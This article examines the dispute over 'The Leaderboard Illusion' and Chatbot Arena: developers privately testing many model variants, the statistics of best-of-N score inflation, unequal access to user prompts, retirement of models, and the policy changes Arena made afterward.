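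Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Its newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to The Logic. The researchers disclosed that the study grew out of Cohere's experience. In November 2024 they asked the operators why a Cohere model appeared in so few battles, and learned in those discussions that some developers were testing several variants at once. Cohere stood to gain from the criticism, so the operators' detailed reply is a useful check on it.

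### How the auditors found the private variants

Chatbot Arena left private variants out of the battle records it released, so "The Leaderboard Illusion" uses separately collected data. From January to March 2025, a script recorded 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" and recorded answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta". The question also kept the script's votes out of the ranking, because the site discards conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

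"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 64 private models to ten providers and could not identify the providers of another 14. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, Google had ten, Amazon had seven and academic laboratories had none. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43.

A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several of the site operators' own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the auditors had to reassign them. But the count of 27 Meta variants looks fairly solid. Twenty of them identified themselves as Meta's in at least eight battles each, and the other seven, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, did so in one to four. The operators did not dispute the count in their reply.

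### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model. With 3,000 votes each, their scores have a standard error of about 6.3 points, so some copies score higher than others by luck. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the expected result is

E[best score] = μ + c × σ

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws c is about 2.0, so the best copy scores about 13 points above its true strength.

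Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of 27 observed scores is on average about 42 points above the mean. True differences account for about 91% of the variance, so on average 38 of the 42 points are real and four are luck.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Differing variants: total gain | Part of the total that lasts |
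|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

New votes reduce the effect of luck on the score because new voters have no reason to favor the variant that happened to win. If the test votes still count toward the score, the 13 points due to luck shrink to about six after another 3,000 votes and to about one after 27,000. The 38 points remain however many votes are added, because voters actually prefer that variant.

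Even 13 points can matter near the top of the leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the first-placed model was winning 58% of its battles against the model in 20th place. That is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place, so 13 points would be worth about four places.

This gain comes on top of the luck that already inflates high scores on any leaderboard, an effect that *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines.

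### The dispute over the size of the gain

The auditors' preprint gives inconsistent figures for the gain in the same simulation. The main text reports about 100 points from testing ten variants, while an appendix reports 50 points from 20 variants. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the auditors reported a gain of 100 points from 20 variants.

These figures all depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. The operators rightly objected that the auditors had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and the 100-point figure does not measure anything that happened on Chatbot Arena.

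LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a simulation of identical variants, starting from real Arena data, in which the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points. The auditors' appendix gives 18 for identical variants, using an approximation that somewhat overestimates the gain. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck raises the score, but they disagree over whether the gain from choosing among different variants should count as a distortion.

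The auditors also ran two small experiments on the site. In one, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The operators replied that the auditors had left out the confidence intervals, which were ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower. With intervals that wide, two identical models would typically score about 14 points apart, so a 17-point gap is not unusual.

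However, overlapping intervals don't refute the auditors' argument that a developer can benefit from luck by entering the same model twice. The experiment shows this happening, though probably with fewer votes than a normal test, since by the usual formula the intervals correspond to only about 600 to 1,200 votes per copy.

The other experiment compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which did well on different internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If these scores were about as uncertain as the smaller model's, the gap is a little over two standard errors and probably reflects some real difference. The gap is consistent with a standard deviation of 20 points between variants, but also, since this is only one pair, with much larger or smaller values.

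The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 no longer names Meta and attributes the 27 variants to "one provider". The slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues show a simulation of two competing developers. In the preprint's description of the simulation, the developer with the weaker family of models comes out ahead because only that developer can test several variants and choose the best.

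### Was private testing a secret?

The auditors called private testing an undisclosed policy, and the operators replied that their rules had been public since March 2024. The policy published by LMSYS (2024) allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, and it limited the leaderboard to publicly released models. But it did not mention testing many variants at the same time, which makes best-of-N selection possible. The operators promised in their reply to state this explicitly, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did so in mid-2025.

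LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. The auditors counted six from Cohere and said the company had never tested privately before preparing the study. Both accounts can be true, because a rule open to everyone may still mainly benefit the developers who know about it. The auditors had learned about parallel testing only by asking.

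### Is finding the best model a benchmark's job?

In their first public response, the operators said their policy stopped developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because the site published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a developer can look at all the scores before deciding which model to release. He wanted the site to publish how many variants a developer tested for each top model, along with the scores of the unreleased ones.

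The operators' better argument is that selection is useful. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, helping developers choose their best model is "part of a benchmark's job". In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for the preferences of millions of people. If a developer has 27 candidates and releases the one that voters like most, users get a model that people actually prefer, so the 38 lasting points in the calculation are not an error in the score.

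The argument is sound as long as the score tracks quality among the variants being compared. If ρ is the correlation between quality and Arena score in that group, then in a simple linear model, choosing the highest scorer out of 27 raises the score by about two standard deviations but quality by only about 2ρ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, quality improves by 0.6 standard deviations. Variants of one model often share the same abilities and differ mainly in their final training, so the correlation may well be lower among them than across the whole leaderboard. If they differ mostly in length and tone, a developer can gain 38 real points without making the model much better.

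Unequal testing also makes scores harder to compare. If two developers have equally good sets of candidate models, but one tests 27 and the other tests one, the first developer's released model will rank higher. It deserves to in the narrow sense that voters prefer it, but the ranking would mislead a reader who takes it as evidence of which company builds better models. Publishing the number of variants each developer tested would help such readers and still let developers use the site to choose a model.

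### Who receives the data

Private testing also gives developers more data, since every battle sends a user's prompt to two models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see every prompt it receives. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to rely on public data or ask Arena's operators for a 20% sample of their models' battles.

The auditors estimated from the number of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models another 8.9%. LMArena complained that a figure of 8.8% for open-source models ignored open-weight ones such as Llama, and gave 40.9% as the correct share for open models. The auditors' two groups add up to 38.6%, but this total measures something different, because the auditors divided up the individual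 requests to models, while LMArena describes its figure as the share of battles involving an open model.

Large developers received more data partly because the site showed their models more often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the battles the auditors recorded, compared with a peak of 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. These are the highest values from many small daily samples (OpenAI's was 34 battles out of 100), so luck inflates them somewhat. The operators confirmed that they deliberately show new and leading models more often, because users want to try them and new models need votes. They reweight battles when computing scores, which addresses bias in the ranking but not the difference in data.

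Entering more variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Past prompts are useful partly because users repeat prompts. Among 197,217 single-message prompts that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, an average of 20% each month were duplicates. About 7% of December's prompts appeared word for word in January. But most prompts were new, so a developer could not prepare for the leaderboard by memorizing old ones.

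To estimate how much the data helps in training, the auditors trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

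| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the abstract. If human voters had made the same choices as GPT-4o, the improvement would equal about 200 Arena points.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result isn't reliable evidence about scores on the live site. The Leaderboard Illusion cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena rankings. But that correlation describes how the test ranks models in general, and doesn't show that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters as it does with GPT-4o. The gain with voters could be much smaller than 200 points. It is unlikely to be zero, since most models in the RSI Arena experiment,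 where people voted, improved after their developers received the votes.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the training helped on Arena prompts without making the model better in general. This is possible, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and would probably miss an improvement in conversation. Arena prompts come from real users, so a model that answers them better may also be more helpful elsewhere. A blind comparison on prompts from another chat service would test this more directly.

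The final complaint in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was about retired models. By spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Retirement affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly modest difference. The paper used simulations to show that retiring models can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking if users' prompts change over time or if too few battles connect different groups of models. The models and win rates in these simulations were invented, so the results don't show that retirement had distorted the real ranking.

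### What Arena changed

The auditors made five main recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score | No. Developers receive results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only "our system's constraints" |
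| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No. Age, price, score and availability can all lead to retirement |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Yes, since June 2025 |

Arena also made its own changes. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models, which limits the total amount of private testing. A developer that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which directly addresses the problem with Maverick.

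The change most relevant to best-of-N selection is that Arena now labels the score of any privately tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. The operators' original plan applied only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and required 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers more models but has no stated vote threshold. The threshold matters because a private test can now end after as few as 1,000 votes, and at that point the highest score among 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high. The label addresses only score inflation from luck, and readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

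In mid-2025, Arena's operators promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, so that others could reproduce it. By April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), they promised only "a fraction of the data". Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models.

Hays and colleagues prove that, under Arena's current method, a developer can improve its best rank by publicly entering several copies of one model. They propose a way to remove this benefit of luck without banning multiple entries. Each developer would also have to rank its own models, and if the votes contradicted that order, all the models involved would receive the lowest of their scores.

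For example, if Cohere had ranked the 1052-point copy of Aya-Vision-8B first, both copies would have received 1052. If it had ranked the other copy first, the scores would have stayed at 1069 and 1052. Either way, Cohere's best score would have been that of the copy it ranked first, as if it had entered only that one. The method applies to models on the public leaderboard, so using it for private tests would require developers to rank their variants before seeing any scores.
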